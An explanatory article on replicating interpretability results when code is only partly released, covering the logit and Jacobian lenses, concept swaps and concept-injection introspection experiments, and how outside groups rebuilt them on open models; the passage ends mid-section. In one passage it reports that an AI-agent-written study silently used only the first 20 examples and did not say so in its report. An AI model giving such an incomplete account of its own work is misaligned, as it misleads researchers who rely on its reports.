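# Replicating a published interpretability result when part of the code has to be rewritten

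## What is there to reproduce in an interpretability result?

Interpretability is the study of how neural networks arrive at their outputs. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) describes the aim of the mechanistic branch, which looks inside the network, as knowing a network's mechanisms well enough to predict its behaviour or reach some other practical goal, such as controlling it more precisely. In one common approach, researchers break the network into parts, form a hypothesis about what each part does, and test the hypothesis, often by changing a part and watching what happens to the output.

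A published interpretability result is a claim about a network, and the claim depends on a lot of software. Anyone who wants to check it needs that software or has to write it. Authors often release only part of it, for reasons ranging from trade secrecy to code that runs only on their own machines.

### Activations, layers and the residual stream

Most of these networks are transformers, the design behind today's large language models. A transformer takes in text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts the next one. It turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. The numbers it computes along the way are its activations. They depend on the input, unlike its weights, which are fixed by training.

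Each token position has a running vector of its own, and researchers call this vector the residual stream. A layer does not replace it. The layer reads from it and adds to it twice, once through attention, which brings in information from other positions, and once through a feed-forward block, which works on each position alone. Rai, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models*, write the update at layer l as

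hₗ = hₗ₋₁ + aₗ + fₗ

where h is the residual stream at one position, a is what attention adds and f is what the feed-forward block adds. To give an idea of the size: the model in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) has 32 layers and a residual stream of 4,096 numbers. A ten-token prompt therefore leaves 320 vectors of that length to look at, one per position after each layer, before anyone counts the activations inside the layers.

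After the last layer, the network multiplies the residual stream by a matrix called the unembedding to get one score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. A function called softmax then turns the logits into probabilities, as *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) explains. In a model that writes from left to right, each position can draw only on itself and the positions before it. Only the last position therefore has access to the whole prompt, and its logits determine the next token.

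### Reading an activation and changing one

A readout translates an internal activation into something a person can read and leaves the run alone. The simplest is the logit lens. Ordinarily the network applies the unembedding matrix, W, only at the very end. The logit lens applies it early, to the residual stream at some middle layer, after the usual rescaling step (LayerNorm):

LogitLens(hₗ) = LayerNorm(hₗ) W

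*What do your logits know?* (2026) explains that the method's highest-scoring tokens are the ones the network would predict if the remaining layers added nothing.

An intervention changes the activation while the model is running. Suppose a researcher suspects that some direction in the residual stream stands for the sea. One recipe is to run the model on sentences about the sea and on sentences about other things, average the activations of each group at layer 16, and subtract one average from the other. The difference, v, is a concept vector. The researcher could apply the logit lens to v, and if "ocean" and "waves" came out on top, that would be mildly encouraging. To intervene, the researcher catches a fresh run at layer 16 and adds a multiple of v:

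h₁₆ → h₁₆ + αv

Every later layer then computes on the altered vector. If the model starts to write about tides when asked about its weekend, v has some causal influence on what it writes. A readout alone cannot show this. Sharkey and colleagues make the same point about probes, small classifiers trained on activations. Probes detect correlations, and the network may not use the information they find.

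Interventions can also copy activations from one prompt to another. *NNsight and NDIF* (Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with the base prompt "The Louvre is located in the city of". The experimenters replace the layer-5 vector at the last token of "Louvre" with the one at the last token of "Colosseum" from a parallel prompt. The model then answers Rome instead of Paris.

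### The components, and which of them outsiders get

The sea experiment has six components: the model's weights, the prompts, the fitted object (here v), the intervention harness, the outcome measure, and the statistical summary that reduces many runs to a few figures. The intervention harness is the code that changes the activations during a run and records what the model then does.

A model's weights are either fully available or not available at all. Anyone can download the weights of an open model, but companies keep those of closed models to themselves, so outsiders who want to repeat an experiment on a closed model have to use a different one, as they did with concept injection, an experiment on Anthropic's Claude models. This is less of an obstacle for most academic work, which uses small open models anyway. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues surveyed 184 interpretability papers and found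 that 60.6% of those since February 2023 studied models scoring below 40% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. Memory can be an obstacle with large open models, since one with 530 billion parameters takes up about a terabyte of GPU memory before any experiment begins.

Papers usually print their prompts or attach them as a file, but they are more likely to leave out the rule used to choose them. *The Story is Not the Science* (Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues, 2026) presents an automated evaluator that runs the code behind interpretability studies. Some faults, including missing selection criteria, surfaced only when the evaluator tried to reproduce a result. For chat models, a list of prompts may also omit the hidden text around each message (system instructions and markers for whose turn it is).

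The fitted object is whatever the researchers computed from data in order to read or steer the model. It may be a concept vector, a probe, or a lens, which in its more elaborate forms includes a matrix that maps a middle layer's activations onto the last layer's. It may also be a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large set. Researchers may release the object, the code that fits it, both or neither. A concept vector for a model of the size above is 4,096 numbers and would fit in an email. A full set of sparse autoencoders takes much more storage, and much more compute to train again. Sometimes someone else supplies the missing part. Anthropic published *jacobian-lens* as an unmaintained reference implementation of its Jacobian lens, and the *jacobian lens* folder on Hugging Face, a public repository of models and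 software, offers lenses already fitted with that code to specific models.

The harness is harder to move between laboratories. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues describe how researchers have traditionally copied and altered the model's code, or written custom hooks (functions that run whenever the computation reaches a chosen point) for each experiment. On a small model, this mostly just makes the code untidy. On a model that spans many machines, the experiment's code has to work with the code that splits up the weights, runs the parts in parallel and compresses the numbers, so an outside group has to duplicate the whole environment to repeat the experiment. A company's harness may also depend on in-house software for serving its models that the company doesn't want to publish.

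Some outcome measures are harder to copy than others. For the Louvre prompt, comparing the logits of "Paris" and "Rome" is enough. For the sea experiment, somebody has to decide whether a paragraph is about the sea, and researchers often leave that decision to a judge model, a second language model with grading instructions. A paper may print the instructions but omit the exact version of the judge, and if the judge is a commercial model, its owner may retire it. A repository may also lack the code for whole evaluations. Bai and colleagues found neither the code for the probes nor the scripts for the adversarial attacks in the repository for a paper on erasing concepts from language models, although the paper reports results from both.

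The last thing to reproduce is the statistics. The paper gives the final figures, but without the individual runs a reader cannot recompute them or see how much the results varied between runs. Missing tests of statistical significance were the most common consistency failure that Bai and colleagues recorded.

Their main finding is that over 90% of the 30 studies they examined had at least one reproducibility failure. This is not an estimate of the rate in the published literature, because AI agents produced 20 of the 30 studies. The failures also vary widely in severity. One human-written repository contained a notebook that would not open because of an unclosed bracket, which a reader can fix in a minute. Missing probe code takes more work to fix because somebody has to write it.

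NeurIPS, one of the main machine-learning conferences, allows papers to release only part of their code. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) includes the conference's checklist, which does not require code but does require "some reasonable avenue for reproducibility". Detailed instructions or access to a hosted model can be enough. *Position* (2026) found that fewer than half of the accepted papers at the vision and machine-learning conferences it examined came with training code.

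In *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Open Science in AI*, Gundersen, Cappelen and colleagues (2024) tried to replicate 30 highly cited AI studies. They reproduced, at least in part, 86% of those that shared code and data (six of seven) and 33% of those that shared only data (five of fifteen). Surprisingly, it made no difference whether the shared code was poorly documented or incomplete. This is encouraging for anyone working from a partial release, but the sample is small, the studies come from AI in general, and researchers who share code may be more careful to begin with. *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* (2026) applies the same two percentages to a decade of papers and estimates that reproducibility rose from 28% in 2014 to 64% in 2024. That estimate rests on the same small sample, and it reflects how much researchers share more than how often replications succeed.

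### What the libraries supply

Standard machine-learning software is designed for training models and makes it awkward to access the internals of a trained one. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) presents the TransformerLens library as a solution, and NNsight is another. Both let researchers record or overwrite activations at named points inside the model without having to write the hook code from scratch.

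Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues demonstrate NNsight on Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, with the prompt "The truth is the". Their code sets three neurons in layer 16 to 10 at the last position, and the model continues with "lie" instead of "truth". The intervention takes three lines in NNsight, compared with six in plain PyTorch, the framework NNsight is built on. NNsight can also send the experiment to NDIF, a shared service that hosts large models, so outside researchers don't need their own hardware to run them.

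Those three lines don't show why the value should be 10. In an earlier version of the same paper, the demonstration uses a slightly older Llama and the value 5, applied at every position in the prompt. Both versions report the same reversal, and someone working only from the description "activated three neurons" could have written either. The library handles the low-level code, but the researcher still has to choose the layer, position, strength, prompts, fitted object, outcome measure and statistics.

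The library used to load a model can also affect its internal values. TransformerLens used to rewrite every model in its own code, which can introduce small numerical differences from the original, as Dumas (2025) points out in *nnterp*. Larson (2026) announced in *TransformerLens 3.0* that the library now wraps the Hugging Face version of a model, as NNsight already did. The new loading method also no longer adjusts the weights by default. The old one, for instance, merged the scaling step into the next matrix and centred the values that layers write into the residual stream. Such adjustments are meant to leave the model's predictions unchanged, but they change the activations in between. According to the TransformerLens migration guide, anyone whose analysis relies on the adjusted activations has to switch the old processing back on. A concept vector computed under one setting may not fit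 the other.

### Claim or rewrite?

People repeat a result with whatever mixture of these components they can get, and the words for doing so have the following working senses:

- A rerun is the authors' own code on the authors' own inputs, unchanged.
- A partial reimplementation uses some released artefacts (anything the authors published for reuse, from prompts to fitted matrices) and rewrites the other components.
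- A reconstruction rebuilds a component from its written description because the original is unavailable, as *JLence*, a GitHub project, does for the Jacobian lens.
- A replication is a new test whose outcome, positive or negative, counts as evidence about the original claim.

If a repetition with rewritten parts gives a different answer, the claim or the rewrite may be wrong, and a faulty rewrite may not produce an error message. Dumas reports that from version 4.54 of Hugging Face's transformers library, the layers of Llama and Qwen models return their activations directly instead of inside a container, and that this change caused silent bugs in many interpretability experiments. For example, a harness might add the sea vector to the first item of whatever a layer returns. Before the update, that item held the activations for the whole batch of prompts, but now it holds only those for the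 first prompt. The harness therefore steers only that prompt and records a much weaker effect than the paper did.

A discrepancy can just as well come from a fault in the original study. One of the agent-written studies that Bai and colleagues checked reported a correlation of 0.66 for the circuit it had identified. When an evaluator repeated the study, the correlation was 0.72. The evaluator had used the full dataset, as instructed, but the original code had used only the first 20 examples, which the report did not mention. Bai and colleagues could trace the discrepancy because they had the original code, and without it they could not have told which result to distrust.

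## What happened when the Jacobian lens was repeated from partly released code?

In July 2026, Anthropic's interpretability team published *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew et al., 2026), a study of Claude models that describes a readout called the Jacobian lens. The team used the lens to argue that a small share of what a model represents works like a global workspace, some neuroscientists' term for the brain activity that a person can talk about and reason with. Anthropic released code for the lens. Outsiders have since repeated parts of the study on open models, writing much of the remaining code themselves.

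### How the lens works

The logit lens treats a middle layer's vector as if it were in the last layer's coordinates. This works well late in the network and poorly earlier on. The Jacobian lens first converts the vector to those coordinates, using a measurement of what the layers in between do to it.

Suppose a researcher nudges one number in the residual stream at layer 16 by 0.01, and one of the numbers at the final layer moves by 0.03. The ratio is 3. A Jacobian is the full grid of such ratios, with a column for every number at layer 16 and a row for every number at the final layer. It holds only for tiny nudges, since the network is not linear, and it changes from prompt to prompt. Gurnee and colleagues therefore average it:

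Jₗ = E[∂h_final(t′) / ∂hₗ(t)]

Here t is the position of the nudge, and t′ is the same position or any later one. E averages over positions and over 1,000 passages of 128 tokens. A grid computed from a single prompt would mix the model's general tendency to output a word with its use of the word in that context. Averaging keeps the general tendency. Including later positions lets the lens detect words that the model may not output until later.

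To read an activation, the researcher multiplies it by this matrix and then unembeds it as usual, with the same rescaling and the same matrix W as in the logit lens:

lens(hₗ) = unembed(Jₗhₗ)

The Jacobian lens is the same as the logit lens when Jₗ is the identity matrix, which leaves a vector unchanged. For the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the Jacobian lens shows "spider" in Claude's middle layers, although the word appears in neither the prompt nor the answer.

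For each passage, fitting the lens requires one backward pass (a calculation that traces an output back to whatever influenced it) for every number in the residual stream, so a model with a residual stream of 4,096 numbers needs 4,096 backward passes. But a few passages are enough. On Claude Sonnet 4.5, the Jacobian lens beat the logit lens with only ten.

### From reading to writing

Multiplying W by Jₗ gives one vector per token at each layer. The vector for "spider" is a direction in the residual stream, and the larger an activation's component in that direction, the higher the lens ranks "spider". Gurnee and colleagues also use these vectors to change the model's activations. They steer the model by adding a multiple of a vector to the residual stream, and ablate a concept by removing the activation's component along its vector. In a swap, they measure how much of each of two vectors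 the activation contains, exchange the two amounts and leave the rest of the activation unchanged.

Swapping "spider" for "ant" changed the answer from 8 to 6. The swap produced the predicted answer on 50 such two-step questions in 70% of trials on Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and in 54% on the smaller Haiku 4.5. Gurnee and colleagues also swapped France for China in prompts about France's capital, language and continent, to see whether different tasks use the same vector. Swaps across countries, months, animals and number words worked in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 at double strength.

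Gurnee and colleagues call the proposed workspace the J-space. There are more token vectors than dimensions, so combining enough of them can produce any activation. The J-space contains only the activations you can get by adding together a few token vectors, usually no more than 25, in positive amounts. They split concept vectors into a part inside the J-space and a remainder. The inside part held 6–7% of the variance (roughly, of the vector's squared length), but swapping concepts along it brought the new concept into the model's top five answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% for the remainder.

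The last claim by Gurnee and colleagues relevant here is selectivity, meaning that the model needs the J-space for some tasks but not others. Asked for a famous author in the language of a Spanish passage, the model names García Márquez. When they swap "Spanish" for "French" in the J-space, it names Victor Hugo, but it still writes fluent Spanish if asked to continue the passage. In a broader test, they ablated the ten most active token vectors at each position. At the heaviest setting, accuracy on multi-step questions fell to near zero, while scores on multiple-choice knowledge questions and sentiment classification barely changed.

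### What Anthropic released

Outsiders cannot rerun the original experiments because Claude's weights are private, but they can get the *jacobian-lens* repository. Its README describes code that fits a lens to an open model, applies it, and draws an interactive grid of the top word at each layer and position. A notebook walks through all of these steps. The repository also contains prompts for replicating the experiments and comparing lenses, but not model weights or the text Anthropic used for fitting.

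The README mentions no code for swapping, steering or ablation, and the paper describes the released code as covering lens training and inference. The paper gives formulas for steering and swapping, so a programmer can implement both from the description. *Jacobian Lens Playground*, a third-party web tool, already offers both.

Rewriting the lens is harder than it looks from the formula. The notes to *J-Lenses for Olmo 3 7B across training*, a set of lenses for another open model, record four wrong attempts. Each produced plausible numbers, and the developer found the mistakes only by comparing the results with a published lens. One convention the developer had to get right was whether "layer 16" means the residual stream before or after layer 16 adds to it.

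### Who repeated what

Four repetitions cover most of the paper's main claims. Anthropic asked Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, for a public review and shared an advance draft, which gave his group the earliest access. *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* (Nanda, Blank and Bhatia, 2026) includes the group's own experiments. *JLence* rebuilds the method on a Mac. A self-described beginner tested the lens on GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, and another independent experimenter used Llama-3.3-70B, a much larger model from Meta.

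| Repetition | Models | Starting material | Rewritten or newly made |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nanda and colleagues | Qwen 3.6 27B | Advance draft of the paper | Lens (25 passages), test questions, interventions |
| *JLence* | Qwen2.5 1.5B and 7B, Gemma-2 2B and 9B | Method description in a blog post | Everything |
| GPT-2 | GPT-2 small and medium | Paper, with the released code as a reference for checks | Lens (30 passages, later 150), outcome measures |
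| Llama | Llama-3.3-70B | Released lens code | Splitting of concept vectors, injection experiment |

Nanda and colleagues found the lens cheap and fairly easy to rebuild. A coding agent given the paper rebuilt it "pretty well", though they recommend checking its work. They also fitted a lens to a 397-billion-parameter Qwen model in about an hour on eight H200 GPUs by using only four passages.

### Reading words that the model does not say

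The GPT-2 repetition produced the most negative result. For 60 prompts, the experimenter compared how high each lens ranked the token the model was about to predict. The logit lens did better at all 11 layers tested in GPT-2 small. In GPT-2 medium, the Jacobian lens did better at only one of 23 layers, by a single rank.

The experimenter presented this as a test of the paper's statement that the Jacobian lens corrects for changes in representation between layers. But Gurnee and colleagues report the same weakness. On Sonnet 4.5, the Jacobian lens was worse at predicting the next token than both the logit lens and the tuned lens, which researchers train to match the model's final prediction. They call this "a feature rather than a defect". Their claim is about concepts that the model computes on the way to an answer. If a model has just read about a funeral and is about to write "the", a lens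 that shows "grief" fails the GPT-2 test, even though it may be doing what its designers want.

Gurnee and colleagues tested that claim on prompts with a known intermediate concept. The concept had to be absent from the prompt and different from the predicted output, and a lens succeeded if it ranked the concept near the top at some layer. The Jacobian lens beat the other two lenses on all six kinds of prompt, although its lead over the logit lens was modest on two of them. The GPT-2 repetition has no comparable test.

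A second measure is the probability that each lens gives to the five tokens after the predicted one. This is closer to the definition of the Jacobian lens, which averages over later positions. The Jacobian lens did worse at all five distances, by 8 to 9 nats on GPT-2 small. A gap of 8 nats means that it gave the correct token about one three-thousandth as much probability. Still, the lens is meant to find words the model is disposed to say across many contexts, and the paper does not claim that it forecasts the next five tokens.

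A gap that large might also mean that the lens was a poor fit. The first few positions in a passage often have abnormally large activations, which can dominate an average. When the experimenter left out the first 16 positions on the substitute model, the Jacobian lens's average rank for the correct token in the early layers improved from 8,320 to 1,937, and leaving out the first 32 improved it to 408. The logit lens still did better at every layer, with ranks in the single or low double digits. Gurnee and colleagues had tried leaving out the first several tokens on the original model, Sonnet 4.5, and saw no meaningful improvement.

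More data did not help either. When the experimenter kept only the largest 1% of the entries in Jₗ, the Jacobian lens scored best at seven of the 11 layers, but this success was spurious. Across all 60 prompts, it ranked only nine different tokens first, all of them filler such as commas and spaces. Common tokens are often correct, so a lens can score well on this measure while ignoring the prompt.

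Another person who fitted a lens to GPT-2 medium found the same weakness at next-token prediction and reduced it by adding a multiple of the identity matrix to Jₗ. At layer 12, the adjusted lens scored 0.294 and the logit lens 0.275. Much of this improvement is automatic, because replacing Jₗ with the identity matrix gives the logit lens, so adding more of the identity makes the adjusted lens more like the logit lens. This does not explain the adjusted lens's small lead at layer 12.

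Nanda and colleagues tested the paper's claim about intermediate concepts. They wrote new questions that Qwen could answer without writing out its reasoning, and changed the scoring. Multilingual prompts and prompts with a typing error gave clear successes. Scores for word association looked poor, but they count it as a success too, because their dataset accepted only one correct word per prompt and, when they inspected examples by hand, related words ranked much higher than unrelated ones. This is a reasonable defence, although they made it after seeing the scores.

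The poetry and arithmetic replications failed, and Nanda and colleagues give "experimenter error or worse model capabilities" as possible reasons. The review doesn't establish which is right. If the experimenters made a mistake, the failures are not evidence about the lens either way, but if Qwen doesn't plan its rhymes or hold intermediate sums the way Claude does, they show a real limit on how far the claim extends.

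Some other experiments gave weaker versions of the original results. Gurnee and colleagues found that the token vectors fall into three groups of layers, with the workspace in the middle group. Nanda and colleagues saw four or five overlapping groups in Qwen. Nanda and colleagues also had "moderate success" with an experiment in which the model holds a concept in mind while copying an unrelated sentence. The original experiment generally worked better in larger Claude models, so a weaker effect in Qwen is not surprising.

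The group also found a result that was not in the paper. On ambiguous text such as puns and crossword clues, the lens showed Chinese phrases meaning "what does this mean", which are single tokens in Qwen's vocabulary. Steering against these tokens made the model more likely to miss a pun, but ablating them had little effect. The group had also picked the prompts by hand because the phrases showed up strongly in them. Even so, a lens that only tracked the next word would be unlikely to show those phrases there.

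*JLence* also includes a reading test, with a prompt that asks for the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower is located. On Gemma-2 9B, the Jacobian lens ranked "Paris" first by layer 25, six layers before the logit lens did. But Paris is the answer, so a lens that skips ahead to the output, as Gurnee and colleagues say the tuned lens does, would also find it early. France is better evidence because it is an intermediate step that the prompt doesn't name, and it ranked just below Paris from layer 25 to layer 40.

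### Swapping one concept for another

Swaps also worked on the open models, but it is less clear what was swapped. Nanda and colleagues asked Qwen to think of an item in a category and then name it. Swapping the item's vector for another had a "weak but positive" effect on Qwen's answer.

Their result on multi-step facts is harder to reconcile with the paper. Swapping France for China could change the answer from Paris to Beijing for two reasons. The model may have worked out the country first and then looked up its capital, or the vector for France may contain some of the vector for Paris, so that the swap simply edits the answer. Gurnee and colleagues ruled out the second explanation on Sonnet 4.5 by also swapping the answers directly and comparing the depths at which the two swaps worked. Swapping the intermediate concept took effect about 17% of the network's depth earlier, so the model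 was evidently using that concept before it had an answer.

On Qwen, swapping the answer was always the more effective of the two swaps. Nanda and colleagues suspect that their questions were too easy and relied on closely related pairs such as France and Paris. They may well be right, but then their multi-step result can't distinguish a model that reasons in steps from one whose concepts overlap. Nanda's review names poetry, arithmetic and multi-step recall among the most persuasive evidence in the original paper, and on Qwen the first two failed and the third was ambiguous. The review nevertheless describes the core claims as replicated. Its Qwen results support this better for the lens as a readout than as a guide to the steps in the model's reasoning.

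*JLence* repeated the France-to-China swap with more striking results. On the chat version of Gemma-2 9B, the answer for France's capital changed from Paris (probability 0.45) to Beijing (0.42). The answers for its language, continent and currency also changed.

A control failed on two models. Swapping France for China should leave answers about Germany unchanged, and on Qwen2.5 7B it did. But on Qwen2.5 1.5B, the probability of Berlin as Germany's capital fell from 0.48 to 0.008, and on Gemma-2 9B, the model gave Beijing as Germany's capital with a probability of 0.72. The README acknowledges that the edit there amounts to replacing any European country with China, but it still lists the finding as reproduced.

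### Reproducing a reproduction

*JLence* reports replicating five of six findings from a blog post by Nikolenko, who had tried the method on small open models. The README mostly compares its numbers with the post's. According to the README, everything was written from scratch because the post had no public code.

The repeated results are often very close to the published ones. On Qwen2.5 7B, the Jacobian lens's top word matched the model's own prediction 10.7% of the time at layer 19, compared with 2.7% for the logit lens. The post had given 10% and 3% at layer 20. Two people who apply the same description to models of the same size should get similar numbers, so this is good evidence that both programs do the same thing, but much weaker evidence for a claim about Claude.

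*JLence* lists the Jacobian lens's lead in the middle layers as a success. That result matches the post but fits poorly with the paper, in which Gurnee and colleagues found that on Sonnet 4.5 the Jacobian lens was worse than the logit lens at predicting the next token through most of the network. The broader pattern does agree with theirs, with almost no matches in the early layers, a slow rise in the middle and a jump at the end. A reader who sees only the tick beside the finding can't tell which of these results agrees with the paper.

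Another of the five findings is about questions such as what the model wants or fears. For example, Qwen2.5 1.5B calls itself an AI while the lens shows "robot". This matches the post's list item for item, but the README describes the results as anecdotal.

Selectivity, one of the paper's central claims, did not replicate. On Gemma-2 9B, *JLence* removed 40 fixed directions associated with the J-space and, as a control, removed 40 random directions instead. Multi-step reasoning fell by 35.6% without the J-space directions and by 31.8% without the random ones, while simpler abilities fell by 17.4% and 42.9%, respectively. If removing the J-space directions targeted reasoning, it should have hurt reasoning far more than removing random ones did. The language swap was not selective either. Changing "Spanish" to "French" changed the model's answer about the language of a passage, as in the paper,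 but it also made the model continue the passage in French.

The README's explanation is the size of the models and the paper's more elaborate method, which it describes as a reconstruction over a learned dictionary. But in their ablation, Gurnee and colleagues find the ten most active token vectors at each position and remove the activation's component along each, except for tokens the model is about to output. They compute these vectors from Jₗ and W, without training a dictionary, and use the reconstruction method in other experiments. On the Qwen models, *JLence* removed the most active vectors at each position, which is closer to the original method than its README suggests. On Gemma, it used 40 fixed directions, which is further from the original.

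Model size remains a plausible explanation. When Gurnee and colleagues ablated the J-space while a model described its experiences, Haiku 4.5 became incoherent before its descriptions changed in kind, whereas the larger Claude models stayed coherent. But *JLence* tested no models above 9 billion parameters, so it can't separate the effect of size from the effect of a different ablation.

### Choosing the boundary after seeing the result

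The Llama repetition tested the claim that a model can report only the part of a concept that lies inside the J-space. The experimenter made concept vectors for words such as "elephants" and "secrecy" using much the same method as the paper, split each vector into the parts inside and outside the J-space, and scaled both parts to the same length. They then injected each part separately and asked the model whether it noticed an injected thought. For comparison, they read the same activations with a natural language autoencoder, another Anthropic readout, which describes an activation in English sentences. The autoencoder was available only for layer 53, so they fitted the Jacobian lens at that layer.

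Gurnee and colleagues build the inside part of a concept vector from 16 token vectors, whereas the Llama experimenter chose a number r and counted everything along the Jacobian's r strongest directions as inside. With r = 200, the inside part held 6.1% of the variance. The experimenter took this as a sign of a faithful replication because it matched the paper's 6–7%. But that share depends on r, because adding directions raises it, even if they are random. Llama's residual stream has 8,192 dimensions, so 200 random directions would hold about 2.4% of the variance on average.

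With six concepts, the result looked like the paper's. The model's probability of answering "yes" was 0.025 for the inside parts and 0.002 for the outside parts. With 16 concepts, the outside parts got the higher probability of "yes", and the model named the concept from the outside part about half the time but never named it from the inside part.

The experimenter then stopped measuring "yes" answers and counted only whether the model named the concept. Injecting random directions from inside the supposed workspace had produced "yes" probabilities of 0.077 to 0.095, higher than the 0.038 for real concepts, so a "yes" was not evidence that the model had detected anything. The experimenter also reasoned that the outside part, which still held about 94% of the variance, probably contained some of the workspace, so they moved the boundary by trying a range of values for r. At r = 2,000, the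 model named the concept from the inside part 80% of the time and never from the outside part. The rate for the inside part fell at higher values, and they chose 2,000 because it gave the cleanest result.

The new measure was an improvement, and the noise control justifies it. The new boundary is harder to accept, because the experimenter chose it using the outcome the experiment was supposed to test. It would have been fairer to fix r in advance and test new concepts. The closest the experimenter came to this was a follow-up at r = 2,000 that joined the inside part of one concept to the outside part of another. In 12 trials the model named a concept three times, always the inside one. This is consistent with the paper, but it rests on only three answers.

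Injecting the outside parts into neutral text made the concept's token far more likely, by 13.7 to 21.1 nats on average, although the model never named the concept when asked about it. The autoencoder could read both parts.

At r = 2,000, though, the inside part holds about 30% of the variance, while 2,000 random directions would hold 24%. Gurnee and colleagues claimed that a much smaller part, with 6–7% of the variance, is enough for a report. At the setting where the inside part held that share, Llama named only the concepts from outside it.

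## What happened when concept injection was rebuilt on open models?

The question about injected thoughts in the Llama-3.3-70B experiment comes from an Anthropic study, *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026), which asked whether a model can report on its own internal states. Conversation alone can't settle this, because models learn from human writing how people describe their thoughts and can produce similar descriptions regardless of what is happening in their activations. Lindsey therefore injected a known concept into the activations and checked whether the model reported it. Researchers outside Anthropic have since rebuilt the experiment on open models, with results ranging from clear detection to none.

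### How the original experiment works

To make a concept vector, v, for the word "bread", the experimenter runs the model on "Tell me about bread", records the residual stream at the last token before the answer, and subtracts the average of the same measurement for 100 other words. Lindsey made vectors for 50 words this way.

The model then gets a new conversation, in which a researcher says they can inject thoughts into the model's mind and will do so on half of the trials. The harness fills in "Ok." as the model's reply, and the researcher asks: "Do you detect an injected thought? If so, what is the injected thought about?" The harness adds a multiple of v, at the layer v came from, to every position from the line break before this question to the end of the answer. Lindsey tried multiples, or strengths, of 1, 2, 4 and 8 at layers throughout the network, with 50 trials for each combination.

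A judge model, Claude Sonnet 4, scored the answers. To succeed, an answer had to meet four criteria:

- It says that the model notices an injected thought.
- It names the right concept.
- It claims detection before it mentions the concept.
- It is coherent.

The third criterion is there because a model that has already written "bread" for no reason could infer the injection from its own text.

Lindsey also defines introspective awareness by four criteria, which are easy to confuse with the scoring criteria. The model's report of its internal state must be accurate, depend causally on that state, and not rely on the model reading its own output. The report must also come from an internal representation of being in that state, so that the model registers "a thought about bread" and isn't just more likely to say the word. Lindsey acknowledges that the experiment doesn't directly demonstrate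 this last criterion.

Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 succeeded on about 20% of trials at the best strength and layer, which was about two thirds of the way through the network. The production models made no false claims in 100 trials with nothing injected. Injecting the same vectors before unrelated questions, such as whether humans can breathe underwater, didn't make Opus 4.1 say yes more often. Twenty per cent of 50 trials is only ten answers, and Lindsey picked the best of many combinations of layer and strength, so the rate on fresh trials could well be a little lower.

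The paper prints its prompts, word lists and grading instructions in full, but its methods notes and appendix don't point to any code. Its acknowledgements thank two colleagues for the infrastructure that collected activations and sampled answers, so that software was probably in-house. Outsiders had to write their own and run it on other models. The printed grading instructions are useful because they count "I find myself being drawn to the idea of" the word as a success, which someone writing a rubric from the four criteria alone would probably have rejected.

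*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (Macar, Yang and colleagues, 2026) later came with code for running the experiment on open models. This code is the closest thing to an official harness, and Lindsey is one of the paper's co-authors.

### Who rebuilt it, and from what

Neev Parikh put an open-source version of concept injection on GitHub in November 2025. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, built on that code to test two of the largest open models, and reused Parikh's injection strengths for one of them. *Introspection or entropy?*, a forum post that covers 14 models, also extends an existing open-source implementation but doesn't name it. The post uses the same five strengths that Lederman and Mahowald took from Parikh. This suggests that both projects derive from the same code, although two people could choose the same numbers independently.

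The other rebuilds borrowed text and methods more than code. *Latent Introspection* (Pearson-Vogel, Vanek et al., 2026) reused the wording of Lindsey's prompt and some of the control questions, but made its vectors with repeng, Vogel's steering library. *Detecting the Disturbance* (Hahami, Sinha et al., 2026) took its word lists from Lindsey's appendix. *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection* (Zou, Sun et al., 2026) made its vectors the way Lindsey and Macar's group had, and designed a new task. An independent researcher rebuilt the prompt and the scoring for Llama-3.1-405B and found no successes. Nobody reports reusing someone else's vectors, which would be of little use in a different model.

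| Repetition | Models | Layers | Strength | Measure | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pearson-Vogel and colleagues | Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 21–42 of 64, all at once | 20 | Probability of "yes" | 0.3% with the plain prompt, 39.9% with a helpful document |
| Lederman and Mahowald | Qwen3-235B, Llama-3.1-405B | 20–90, one at a time | 3.5–6 (Qwen), 7–10 (Llama) | Judged answers | Frequent detection, rarer correct naming |
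| Macar and colleagues | Mainly Gemma3-27B | 37 of 62 | Mostly 4 | Judged answers | Moderate detection, no false positives |
| Hahami and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B | 0–30 | 1–5 for detection | Logits | A general shift towards "yes", but good localisation |
| Independent researcher | Llama-3.1-405B | 84 of 126, then 70, 90 and 100 | 5–18 | Judged answers, four criteria | 0 of 400 |
| *Introspection or entropy?* | 14 models | Seven depths | 3.5–6 | Mainly logits | No detection advantage on average |
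| Zou and colleagues | Qwen3-4B, Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-3-12B | Chosen per model | Relative to the activation's length | Logits | Localisation well above chance |

The strengths can't be compared across rows, because the vectors they multiply have different lengths. Hahami and colleagues scale every vector to length 1. Zou and colleagues also do this, but then multiply the vector by the length of the activation they are changing, so at a strength of 1 the added vector is as long as the activation. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues compare prompts such as "Please talk about cats" and "Please talk about anything", take the main direction in which the activations differ, and add it at 22 layers.

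The studies also differ in where they inject the vector. Lederman and Mahowald inject it from just before the question to the end of the answer, as Lindsey did. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues inject it only during the first exchange and stop before the question. Hahami and colleagues inject it at the tokens of one sentence, and Zou and colleagues at a single token.

### Noticing an injection without identifying it

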